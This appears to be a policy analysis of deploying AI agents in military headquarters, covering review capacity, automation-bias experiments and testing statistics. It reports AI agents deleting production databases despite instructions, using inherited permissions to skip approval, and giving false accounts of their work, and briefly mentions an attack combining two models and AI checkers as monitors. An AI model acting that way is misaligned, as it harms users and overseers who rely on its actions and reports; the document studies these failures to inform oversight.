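Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, and the software companies responded to their cases by making deletions easier to prevent or undo. A headquarters can use the same methods for its databases, and it can also hold an order for a few minutes before sending it. But none of these measures can undo a missile strike or the harm to a patrol that has walked into a minefield because its map was wrong.

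Outsiders who knew the subject or had a good reason to look found the invented sources. Avianca's lawyers wanted to win their case, and Rudge knew his colleague's field. Even then, about seven weeks passed between the date of Deloitte's report and the newspaper's enquiry. A classified report has no outside readers to catch such errors. Opposing lawyers tell the judge about invented sources, but an enemy who notices that a staff believes something false has good reason to keep quiet.

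Enemies also create false evidence, such as decoys and staged radio traffic. An agent can accept it even if no one has tampered with the agent. No opponent created Lemkin's data to mislead him, so his experience is little guide to how an agent would handle such evidence.

Models also have far fewer public examples of military work to learn from. Developers can train them on vast amounts of software and test each new program automatically. Real operational plans are mostly secret, and a staff may not learn whether a plan was good until it is used in a war. If agents make destructive mistakes in programming, where they have the most practice, there is no obvious reason to expect fewer in military planning. Their mistakes in planning may take a different form, such as the omissions in MA-Bench.

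### Where armed forces are better protected

Lemkin worked without a software developer and gave the agent access that an experienced developer would probably have refused. Military staffs have trained specialists, separate networks, and commanders who must approve important actions. An agent that drafts a strike plan on one network cannot launch anything if the weapons accept orders only from a different network.

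These protections should prevent many failures like Lemkin's. The Amazon and Deloitte cases make them less reassuring, because both companies had professional staff and review rules. At Amazon the agent inherited the engineer's permissions, so it could make a change that normally needed a second approval. A headquarters would create the same gap if it let an agent work under a major's account. The system would record that the major had approved the change, even if the major had never seen it.

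Layered approval stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship but did not save the school in Minab, although no language model is known to have made the mistake there. More layers help only if someone in at least one of them rechecks the evidence. Technical restrictions are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

Political pressure may weaken some of these protections. Kane and Chaudhry describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also required AI to be reliable and controllable, but it named no office to ensure this and directed no money to it. It is therefore risky to assume that every agent has the safeguards a careful administrator would choose, although the memorandum does not prove that units have loosened permissions.

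### Why incident collections cannot give failure rates

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, and it is tempting to calculate from them how often agents fail. The number of published incidents R depends on the number of uses N, the failure rate f, and the share s of failures that become public:

R = N × f × s

Ten public reports of agents deleting databases could reflect very different failure rates. If agents performed one million comparable tasks and one failure in ten became public, the failure rate was one in 10,000. If they performed 100 million tasks and one failure in a hundred became public, it was one in 100,000. The reports can't show which rate is right, because people don't report the tasks in which nothing was deleted. Similarly, a growing number of reports could mean worse agents, more use or more interest from journalists.

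Some failures are also much more likely to become public than others. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on social media, and Amazon's reached the press because employees talked. The opposing side checks court filings, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public list of filings with invented material had several hundred entries by late 2025. Omissions rarely appear in any collection because nobody has a story to tell about a missing sentence. A staff that prepared only for the failures in the collections would guard its databases well but pay too little attention to what its briefs leave out.

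Incident database entries can be misleading even for well-known cases. The AI Incident Database stores an early report that PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old backup and that recovery would take weeks. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions "significant data loss". Both descriptions fitted the situation before Railway recovered the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his records. An estimate of average damage based on these entries would be too high.

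It is also unclear which incidents to count. A collection could list the Kiro case as an AI incident, or omit it because Amazon blames access controls. It could also add a second incident that the Financial Times reported, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon first said only that the second event did not affect a customer-facing service, but later called the claim that it affected the company's cloud business "entirely false".

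Public collections of AI incidents are nearly useless for measuring how often military agents fail. OECD's *AI Integration Poses Risks and Opportunities for Military Command Structures*, an entry in a monitor of incidents and hazards, summarises press articles about possible future risks and records no actual failure. Real military failures may be classified, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that military agents work well. The collections are more useful as a source of test cases. For example, a staff can test whether one of its agents could find a forgotten access key.

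### What to expect

The best-supported prediction is that some military agents will delete or overwrite records that nobody asked them to touch, if their system permissions allow it. Agents from different companies have done this despite clear instructions, and with heavy use, even a very rare mistake will happen regularly. The first cases will probably involve office data such as schedules or supply records, because most military agents work with that kind of data. Staff should be able to undo most of this damage if they keep backups that the agents can't reach.

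The evidence is similarly strong that official military documents will cite invented or wrongly described sources. Lawyers, consultants, police officers and apparently an intelligence analyst have passed on material that a model invented. The Deloitte case suggests that some of these errors will enter after the experts have finished, when someone asks a model to shorten or format the text.

An agent's account of an accident will probably also mislead the people trying to repair the damage, though this is less certain. Replit's agent wrongly said that lost data could not be recovered, and tests of false completion reports show that agents often misdescribe their work, for several different reasons. An officer whose agent has deleted a no-strike list should ask the system's administrator whether a copy exists rather than rely on the agent's answer.

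After a serious failure, the supplier and the users will probably disagree about whether the software or the people were responsible. Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions for the Kiro outage, and Palantir denied responsibility for the data behind the strike in Minab. The evidence is only moderate because it comes from a few public disputes. Armed forces can prepare by keeping logs of which account, agent and person took each action.

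A more serious prediction is that an agent's mistake will contribute to someone's death, most likely because people act on a faulty report or target file rather than because an agent fires a weapon. The case of the Chinese ship shows how this could happen, and the older strikes show that false information can lead to deaths even when many people handle it. However, no case involving an agent has been confirmed, and the civilian deletions are weak evidence about lethal decisions. The prediction is plausible, but there is too little evidence to give it a date or a probability.

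The civilian record doesn't show whether military agents will fail more or less often than civilian ones. They may fail more often because their tasks are harder and fewer outsiders read their work, or less often because their permissions are tighter. There are no comparable figures for either group. The Pentagon could start to produce some by drawing a random sample of GenAI.mil sessions each month and having qualified people compare what the agents reported with what they did.

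## Whether human review can keep up

Checking an agent's report against what it did takes time from people who know the subject, and a headquarters has few of them. Many safeguards against agent errors rely on the same people to check facts, approve targets or confirm plans. A staff's review capacity is the amount of agent output that its qualified people can check properly in the time available. If agents produce more than that, the staff has to check some of it badly or not at all.

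### Minutes per target

The time available for each item is

minutes per item = reviewers × available minutes / items

Central Command generated about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Suppose twelve reviewers, a number chosen only for illustration, had 24 hours to check that many. If they worked without sleep, meals or breaks, each target would get 12 × 1,440 / 1,000, or about 17 minutes, of one reviewer's time. Under more realistic conditions, it would get much less.

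| Working conditions | Minutes per target for each reviewer |
|---|---|
| All twelve work for 24 hours without a break | 17.3 |
| They work 12-hour shifts, six at a time | 8.6 |
| They work shifts, and two people check every target | 4.3 |
| They work shifts, and half the targets need an answer within the same four hours | 2.9 during those hours |

Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk to one person before the strike on the Minab school, would have had 86 seconds per target.

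Richard and colleagues point out that when a system reassigns tasks continuously, its output determines how many items each officer has to watch, whatever the staff's capacity. Officers therefore have the least time for each item when the operation is moving fastest. In research on people who supervise vehicles remotely, the time available to step in was often a better predictor of how well they took over than their experience was.

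### Faster drafting leaves more to check

The Spot Report Agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Suppose a supervisor spends five minutes checking each report, with or without the agent. The total time falls from about 25 minutes to six and a half, but checking rises from 20 percent of that time to 77 percent, which makes it the obvious place to look for further savings.

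A writer who spends 20 minutes on each report can produce three an hour, so a supervisor who checks twelve an hour can keep up with four writers. If each report takes 90 seconds, one writer can produce 40 an hour, and checking them all takes more than three supervisors.

Spot reports will rarely pile up faster than reviewers can check them, because the number of events limits the number of reports. If only three things happen in an hour, the agent saves the writer about 55 minutes, some of which could go to calling witnesses. But an agent can always produce another target nomination, course of action or intelligence summary, so there may eventually be more of these than reviewers can handle.

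MeriTalk reports that an agent from the same Pentagon team saved even more time at the 101st Airborne Division, where it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. It is unclear whether the 15 hours include checking the result. If they don't, and a proper check would take another 20 hours, the agent would still save 65 hours, but the unit would have to set aside those 20 hours for checking.

### What a reviewer has to do

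Suppose an agent writes a two-page brief recommending a strike on a warehouse it identifies as an ammunition depot. The reviewer first has to check the claims against their sources, for example by opening the satellite image and reading the intercept. They also have to look for what is missing, such as a report that an aid agency has rented half the building. Finally, they have to judge whether the agent understood the task. The commander may have wanted to cut off ammunition to one part of the front, while the agent searched for the largest depot in the region.

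A reviewer who reads only the brief can notice that it gives two different addresses for the warehouse, or that its conclusion does not follow from its evidence. To find the aid agency's lease or an intercept about a different warehouse, the reviewer also needs the sources, the commander's order and the means to search independently.

A model's polished writing also removes clues that supervisors used to rely on. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that language models remove signals about who wrote a text. A major who knows that a lieutenant is weak on logistics will read the fuel figures twice. If the lieutenant used an agent, the fuel paragraph will sound as confident as the rest.

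If a reviewer needs 5 minutes to read the brief, 10 to open its sources, 20 to search for what is missing and 5 to compare it with the order, each check takes 40 minutes. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would require 28 reviewers on duty at all times, or 56 people working in two 12-hour shifts.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, reviewers may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and its crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although its combat system had correctly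 identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

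People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20 percent of rounds. The share rose to 25 percent among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. The advice was often right, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

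Kahn and her colleagues addressed this problem by counting how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the others did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others.

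This is encouraging for armed forces, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task in practice, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent, though the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers see this as well-placed trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier's unsupported claim of testing might have the same effect.

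The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to count cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524).

The experiment tested only wrong advice, so it could not show whether people notice what an AI system leaves out. This is the bigger limitation for staff work, because omissions were by far the most common failure in the mission analysis tests. Checking an aircraft identification against a picture is also much easier than checking a ten-page estimate.

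Newer experiments with chatbots are less encouraging. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton School reported three experiments in which more than 1,300 people solved reasoning puzzles. In the first, people who could consult a chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without one when the chatbot's answers were right, and about 15 points lower when the researchers had secretly made them wrong. The researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

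Training did not fully protect doctors from faulty AI advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received sound advice from ChatGPT on six medical cases scored 85 percent, while those who received advice with errors in three of the six scored 73 percent. The trial was small, but diagnosing a patient from written notes and advice resembles intelligence analysis more closely than identifying an aircraft does.

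### A software company that doubled its output

Experiments last minutes, so they can't show what happens to review over months of heavy use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submitted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer with the help of AI, and the company reached it ten months later.

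The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
| An automated AI review | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

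The total number of changes tripled, and the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but came to approve twice as many without a comment. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful review and approved the additional changes without it.

The company still merged about the same share of changes, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to reverse many more changes if the new code had often broken the product.

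It is much weaker evidence that review still worked. A flat merge rate could mean that reviewers had become more lenient. Reversals count only the errors that someone noticed and chose to undo, and He and colleagues warn that reversals miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The flat rates are equally consistent with automated reviewers catching what people used to catch, human reviews never having caught much, or errors being still undetected in the code.

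A headquarters also has fewer ways to discover what its reviewers missed, because it lacks a software company's automatic tests and complaining customers.

Other studies of programming have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people at 224 organisations reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by four of the five agents drew more comments than human changes, but people merged all five agents' changes faster than human ones.

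*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, developers who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. In the military equivalent, an artillery officer's AI-written logistics plan would get an easier review than a logistician's, though it probably needs a harder one.

### How to spend limited review time

Staff who cannot check everything properly have to choose what to check. The twelve reviewers working in shifts have 8,640 minutes a day between them, enough for 216 full checks of 40 minutes each.

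Reviewers could start with the riskiest targets. Full checks of the 150 riskiest would take 6,000 minutes and leave about three minutes for each of the other 850. This focuses effort where a mistake would do the most harm, but only if reviewers can identify those targets. A rule that sorted targets by their recorded category would have treated the Minab school as a military facility. An agent's stated confidence is not a safe guide either. Sorting works better with facts that ordinary software can establish, such as the age of the latest image, the distance to the nearest homes, and whether the action is reversible.

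Random audits can uncover errors that nobody expected, because they don't depend on anyone's judgment of risk. If reviewers fully check 50 of the 1,000 targets, drawn at random, they can estimate how many of the total are wrong. But the estimate is rough. If 30 targets are wrong, the sample will contain none of them about one time in five. An audit also does little to correct errors in the targets it doesn't select, so on average 28 or 29 of the 30 wrong ones would still go forward.

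Staff can test the reviewers, rather than the agent, by secretly planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75 percent. If they also find 30 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total, and about ten got through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

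Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and her colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The method misses any type of error that nobody thinks to plant. It also needs a technical safeguard to ensure that a planted target never reaches a pilot.

A second model can check all 1,000 targets within minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, in which case it will catch far fewer of them. Richard and colleagues add that rewording such a checker's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the checkers' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They consider these checkers better suited to triage than to certification. A staff could therefore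 use one to decide which targets people examine first, but should not treat its approval as a completed review.

Limiting the agent's output is the only one of these remedies that gives reviewers more time for each target. Software could allow the agent to nominate a new target only when reviewers have finished an earlier one, which would mean at most 216 a day. The limit does not make anyone review more carefully, and it delays legitimate strikes, including some against weapons that are firing at friendly troops. Urgent cases would need an exception, which commanders could apply too broadly. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into a conflict, forces have used up their prepared list of targets and start demanding new ones.

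Because these methods miss different things, a staff should combine them. With a limit of 400 targets a day, the twelve reviewers could fully check the 150 riskiest and another 25 at random, and still have about seven minutes for each of the other 225. The staff could plant twenty errors among the 400 to test whether seven minutes are enough.

### One error caught

The late check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship is the best public evidence that human review can stop an agent's or chatbot's error. It also supports the argument that people don't have to check everything equally well, as long as they check hardest before an irreversible action. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. If officers behave the same way, many errors could pass through routine paperwork without leading to a boarding or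 a strike.

But one caught error says almost nothing about how often review works. The catch rate is

errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

The ship case is one serious error that reviewers caught, but the number they missed is unknown. Their catch rate that spring could have been 100%, if this was the only serious error, or 10%, if nine others got through. The source who told Lillis and Cohen about similar hallucinations elsewhere did not say how many were caught in time.

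It is also unclear whether the check on the ship was a routine step or the work of a few careful people. According to Hindustan Times, officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information. Another source said there was no real guidance on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

The missing number could be estimated. Gulf News reports that the three senators calling for an investigation have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access. With that access, investigators could draw a random sample of AI-assisted reports from the same months, trace each one to its sources, and count the errors that reviewers missed.

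Richard and colleagues recommend that staffs also record how often officers reject an agent's recommendations, and why. A high approval rate is hard to interpret without these records, because approvals rise both when an agent improves and when officers stop reading closely. If an officer approves 1,000 targets in a row, including several that the staff deliberately falsified, the staff knows its review has failed.

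## What testing can show before an agent is fielded

A staff could review less of an agent's work if tests had shown which mistakes it makes and how often. But test results are only useful if the agent behaves in the headquarters much as it did in the test, and it may not.

### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case. It consists of a claim about what the system must do to be acceptable, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why test evidence supports a claim about the system in use.

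Suppose the claim is that an agent never drops a protected site when it updates a no-strike list. The evidence is 500 test updates in which every protected site stayed on the list. The argument linking the two is that the test used the same model, tools and kind of list as the headquarters. If the test lists had 200 entries and the real one has 20,000, the agent may drop sites because the real list is too long for it to process at once. The test results would still be accurate, but they wouldn't support the claim about the list the headquarters uses.

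In August 2026 Richard and colleagues concluded that the argument is the weak part of an assurance case for agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and think agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | Example from a headquarters |
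|---|---|---|
| Specifiability (three assumptions) | They can describe in advance how the system may behave, what inputs it will get and what it will connect to | An agent that tracks ships chooses which radars and aircraft to query, so two runs of one test may use different information |
| Stability (three assumptions) | Repeated runs are comparable, results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its objective stays the same | The agent passes its own guesses to the next watch along with real sightings, and the new officer can't tell them apart |
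| Composability (one assumption) | Parts that work separately also work together | Three agents write sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance, but each assumes different troop positions |
| Supervisability (one assumption) | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | An officer approves nearly every reassignment an agent proposes, so in practice the agent decides |

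Models that do well in separate tests can still be unsafe when combined. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack, it is weak evidence of how often cooperating agents fail by accident.

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and from public descriptions of testing, without testing any agents themselves. They accept that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their findings are a good guide to what a tester should question, but they can't show that a particular military agent is unsafe.

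### Claims that testing may still support

Some researchers think nobody can yet support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for operational planning", but testers may be able to support narrower claims as their methods improve.

Testing can show that an agent works within a stated mission envelope, such as drafting fuel estimates for a single brigade's road moves from a database updated that day. Developers of self-driving cars already state the roads, weather and speeds for which they have tested a car. A similar statement is harder to write for war, because the enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed.

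Testers can check the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent might look up the wrong vehicle's fuel consumption and still reach an acceptable total by luck. Checking which table the agent opened would reveal this error, which a test of the total alone would miss.

Claims about hard limits are easier to support when ordinary software enforces the limits. If a program blocks every request to task another brigade's units, testers mainly have to examine that program, which is much simpler than a language model. However, nobody can write such a rule for "respect the commander's intent". The remaining claim is about variation, for example that repeated runs on the same fuel problem differ by no more than 5 percent. Richard and colleagues stress that many methods for supporting these claims are new and that nobody has validated them in command and control.

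They did not assess whether testers can support claims about supervision. Such claims would require experiments on officers and agents together, which their documents did not cover. Testers would also need a measured baseline for the agent's behaviour, since nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right. The gap is serious because the Pentagon has promised both rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network. The experiments with cadets and doctors are a start, but neither group was supervising an agent over a long operation.

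### How many clean runs a rare failure requires

Common failures show up quickly in testing, but a rare one may not appear at all. If an agent fails in a share f of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

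If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, f, is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, when f is small. Showing at that confidence level that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate with 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
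| 1 in 100 | 300 | Ten a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | One a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | One every ten days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | One every hundred days |

If the agent fails once, testers need about 4,700 runs in total to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If engineers then correct the agent, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A supplier that tests twenty versions with this failure rate can expect one to do so. A buyer who sees only that version's results will overestimate its reliability, so the buyer should ask how many versions the supplier tested.

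How long testing takes depends mostly on how hard it is to recognise a failure. A program can compare two no-strike lists in a fraction of a second, so checking the results of 3,000 runs takes less than an hour. If an officer needs 20 minutes to judge each draft plan, checking 3,000 drafts takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Testers can therefore get strong evidence of an agent's reliability much more easily for simple database updates than for plans.

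The runs also have to cover enough different situations. MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis, has ten crises. Running an agent 300 times on each would give 3,000 runs, but if the agent always fails in certain kinds of crisis, the repetitions would add almost no information about how common those kinds are. Ten randomly chosen crises without a failure would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that such crises make up less than about 26 percent of all crises (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). This is a realistic concern because the audit agents described earlier tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

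### Why test results expire

After a model is updated, old test results are weaker evidence about the agent now in use. The new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably. If the new version completes 300 test runs without a failure, those runs alone show only that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To count the old version's 3,000 runs as well, testers would need a reason to believe that the update changed nothing relevant, and a staff that rents a commercial model usually can't see what changed.

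Under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, testers would have to complete 100 runs a day for each important agent to reach 3,000. This is feasible when software grades the runs. If officers grade draft plans at 20 minutes each, each agent would occupy about six of them full time for the month.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour even when nobody updates the model. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing only an agent's memory had this effect. Suppose testers start every run with an empty memory, but after three weeks in a headquarters the agent has saved the note "ford at Site B passable". It now plans with an assumption that was absent from every test. Because the software version is the same, the usual rules don't require anyone to test the agent again.

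A staff could erase the agent's memory after each task, but the agent would then lose useful knowledge. Alternatively, the staff could keep a frozen copy of the tested agent, give it a sample of the live requests that the agent in use receives, and compare the results. A growing difference would show that the agent in use has changed, though not whether it has become worse. Richard and colleagues also suggest giving test results an expiry condition and an owner. For example, approval could lapse after any model update or after 60 days unless a named officer renews it.

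### American testing rules and staffing

US law requires operational testing for major weapons programmes. Hegseth's monthly board can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not that law. An agent that a sergeant builds in an afternoon on GenAI.mil is not a major weapons programme, so its testing depends largely on rules the board can waive.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks the Pentagon's new weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, arguing that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The order reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Many of the 126 posts were already vacant. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints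 new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military personnel in the office before the cut.

The 2026 article describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. But the original order already allowed 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, so 45 may not be a recovery at all.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some of the 92 programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. More worryingly, in February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. Its staff warned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid legally required testing.

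GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the cuts limited how deeply and widely DOT&E could oversee weapons. Ending a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026), but did not identify a case where this had happened. The findings are about weapons in general, and it is unclear whether DOT&E oversees Agent Network.

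The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, according to a GAO report of 14 October covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, but the department accepted GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter.

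President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and since September the CDAO, which runs Maven and GenAI.mil, has become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new name does not change existing AI regulations and that Stanley expects the office's programmes to continue without interruption.

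By late November, however, the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy. An unnamed source told Vincent that the officer who directed Maven had left that post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held it. This makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for a failure, though the office may have told its users privately who that is.

Congress may change some of this. The defence bill that the House passed in July would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). An earlier version from the House Armed Services Committee included both that programme and a framework for deploying models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and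 Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared separate House and Senate committee bills, so neither provision was yet law.

### The dispute over fielding agents now

The case for fielding agents soon starts from the weaknesses of human staffs. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, by an Army reserve officer who led a research team at the think tank CSIS, makes it in most detail. Headquarters have added people to handle more information, and coordinating them slows decisions. Large command posts are also easy targets. They stand out on an image of a brigade's electronic emissions, and Ukraine has destroyed Russian ones with precise artillery. If agents let a smaller staff do the same work, waiting to field them also leads to deaths.

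The CSIS team tried different ways of organising a staff with agents in three scenarios of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The team reports that one design, in which people and agents continuously revise the plan together, did best in all three, but the article gives no scores and no comparison with a staff without agents. The team also warns that many users let a model replace their own thinking.

Human staffs also make mistakes, as the strikes on the embassy in Belgrade and the hospital in Kunduz showed. But critics say hardly anyone has measured how often, so nobody knows whether agents would do better. MA-Bench had no human-written briefs for comparison, and the officers in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment were deliberately overloaded.

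A proper comparison would give the same problems to staffs with and without agents, and have graders judge the products without knowing which group produced them. It would need about 430 products from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 10 to 5 percent in the share with serious errors. Collecting that many is impractical for mission analysis briefs that each take a team a week, but feasible for spot reports.

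Supporters also argue that armed forces learn by using agents, and the volume of use partly supports this. In April, GenAI.mil's weekly agent sessions outnumbered the 3,000 runs in the earlier example by sixty to one, and they involved real work. But armed forces can learn about failures from a session only if someone checks the result. If qualified people checked 3,000 random sessions and found no serious failure, they could put the same bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate at that time. Even that would be weak evidence about targeting, because most of those sessions were office work.

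The Pentagon is probably not learning as much as it could. GAO found that the Defense Department and other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. That review covered buying AI rather than operating it, but the proposal for an incident programme suggests that the House also sees a gap.

Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that the Pentagon should accept more risk when it buys weapons so that troops face less. This makes sense if the main risk is wasting money on a system that testers later reject. But if nobody tests the system properly, troops receive it with its faults and face more operational risk.

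Kane and Chaudhry make the strongest case against the current approach, but they also want the armed forces to adopt AI widely and think many of the old barriers were worth removing. They argue that a military gains more from integrating a technology broadly than from fielding the newest version first, and that officers who encounter failures no one warned them about will stop trusting the model and work around it. On this view, a few more weeks of testing could speed up adoption, though Kane and Chaudhry offer no measurements to support this.

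An agent's errors can spread faster than a person's. An officer who misreads an abbreviation affects one headquarters, whereas a faulty model update can make every connected agent misread it on the same day. A correction can spread just as quickly among connected agents, but only after someone notices the fault, and it can't reverse a strike.

The case for fielding agents now is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others. An agent that drafts routine reports can begin work with modest testing if a person checks each draft and the staff audits a random sample. An agent that proposes targets needs far more evidence first, because its failures may be rare, hard to recognise and impossible to undo. The Pentagon could start by running such an agent alongside a human staff, without acting on its proposals, and counting the serious errors that the agent and the staff each make.
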